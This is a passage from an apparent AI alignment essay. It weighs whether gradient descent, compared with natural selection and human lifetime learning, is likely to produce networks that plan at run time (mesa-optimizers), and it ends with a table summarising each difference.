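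Such data can also make planning unnecessary. A record of good results, such as Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions, gives a network answers to store but not the reasoning behind them. Text that includes the reasoning makes planners more likely, and this effect is probably the larger one because modern models can write at length before they answer.

This difference disappears if the right comparison is with learning within a human lifetime, because children also grow up among planners, hear them explain their choices and copy them.

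### Developers who want planners

Natural selection produced planners without anyone intending it to. Gradient descent has no foresight either, but the people who run it do, and they can choose the tasks, rewards and architecture to encourage planning. *Optimisation* describes a similar case, in which a genetic algorithm only selects, but the programmer who sets it up predicts that its selection will produce something useful.

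Developers have commercial reasons to want systems that can carry out long tasks and cope with new situations. If they see that one training method fails to produce planning, they can try another, as Noci and colleagues did when they trained a transformer directly to look ahead. Natural selection could not identify a missing ability and change its methods to obtain it. Developers can also let a system use more computation at run time when a better answer justifies the wait.

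Developers' choices can also work against planning. Aiming for fast answers that use little compute favours stored responses, and Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training many narrow systems instead of one general system might reduce the chance of producing mesa-optimizers. On balance, the demand for capable systems makes planners more likely, probably by more than any other difference between natural selection and gradient descent. But this reason to expect planners does not depend on human evolution. The more a system's planning comes from its developers' efforts, the less we can learn from it about what gradient descent would produce without those efforts.

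### What remains if lifetime learning is the right match

Pope's view changes the human precedent but does not eliminate it. He accepts that the brain is informative about AI, because some of the same causes play similar roles in brains and networks. For example, he infers that since people need less training data than GPT-4, some architecture must exist that learns from much less. By the same reasoning, if experience turns a child into a planner, some learning process can produce planning.

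Lifetime learning has an advantage over natural selection as a precedent. Natural selection produced human planners once, but lifetime learning has produced them billions of times, in very different surroundings. If each life counts as a training run, the success rate is very high, because nearly everyone who grows up in ordinary conditions learns to plan at least a little.

The runs are far from independent, though, because they all begin with similar inherited brains. Some of what people and animals inherit is already suited to particular tasks. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions hatchling turtles that head for the sea and humans who respond to face-like shapes before birth. Other inherited structures are frameworks that experience fills in. Zador's main example is the place cells of the rat hippocampus. A map of space appears when rat pups first explore outside the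 nest, so the ability to form one is innate. What the map contains depends on where the rat has been.

That example bears directly on planning because Johnson and Redish saw activity in place cells run ahead along possible routes. A rat may learn its way around a maze and when to pause, but it inherits the kind of map that makes look-ahead possible. If humans likewise inherit circuits for simulating and comparing outcomes, then lifetime learning accounts for only part of their ability to plan, and a network that starts from random parameters has to learn during training what humans inherit.

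It is still unclear how much the inherited part contributes. Zador says there is no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse brain lacks. If it uses none, much of the difference between human and mouse planning might come from having more of the same kind of tissue, along with language and teaching, and less of it from special circuits for planning. But mouse brains also evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so this does not show that a general learner with no inherited framework would learn to plan.

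The Sokoban network started from random weights and developed its planning circuits in training, although its built-in grid and repeated ticks served as a framework in roughly the way Zador describes. With a language model, pretraining has already supplied knowledge of the world and many examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. Zador notes that developers who reuse a trained network normally pass on all or most of its connections, while an animal passes on only what fits in its genome. A reasoning model therefore begins reinforcement learning with far more than a newborn inherits, though it may lack the circuits that matter most for planning.

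The table gives the likely direction of each difference, compared with a process that resembled natural selection in that respect:

| Difference | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Effect on runtime planners under gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process changes | A genome of less than 1 gigabyte, which guides the growth of a brain | Every parameter of the network | Somewhat less likely, because there is more room for stored responses |
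| Feedback | One reproductive outcome per life | A slope for every parameter at every step | Less likely if training corrects each output, more likely if it rewards only final results |
| Computation at run time | A brain keeps its state and can go on working | A transformer has a fixed number of layers per pass, but can write and continue | Less likely within one pass, with little effect on written planning |
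| Levels | Shapes a learner, which then updates itself about 1.2 billion times in 20 years | Mostly shapes the policy itself | Somewhat less likely, because less work has to wait until run time |
| Training data | No earlier planners to copy | For language models, text by people who plan | More likely where the text shows the reasoning, less likely where it gives only results |
| Intentions | None | Developers choose tasks, rewards and architectures | More likely, where developers want systems that plan |
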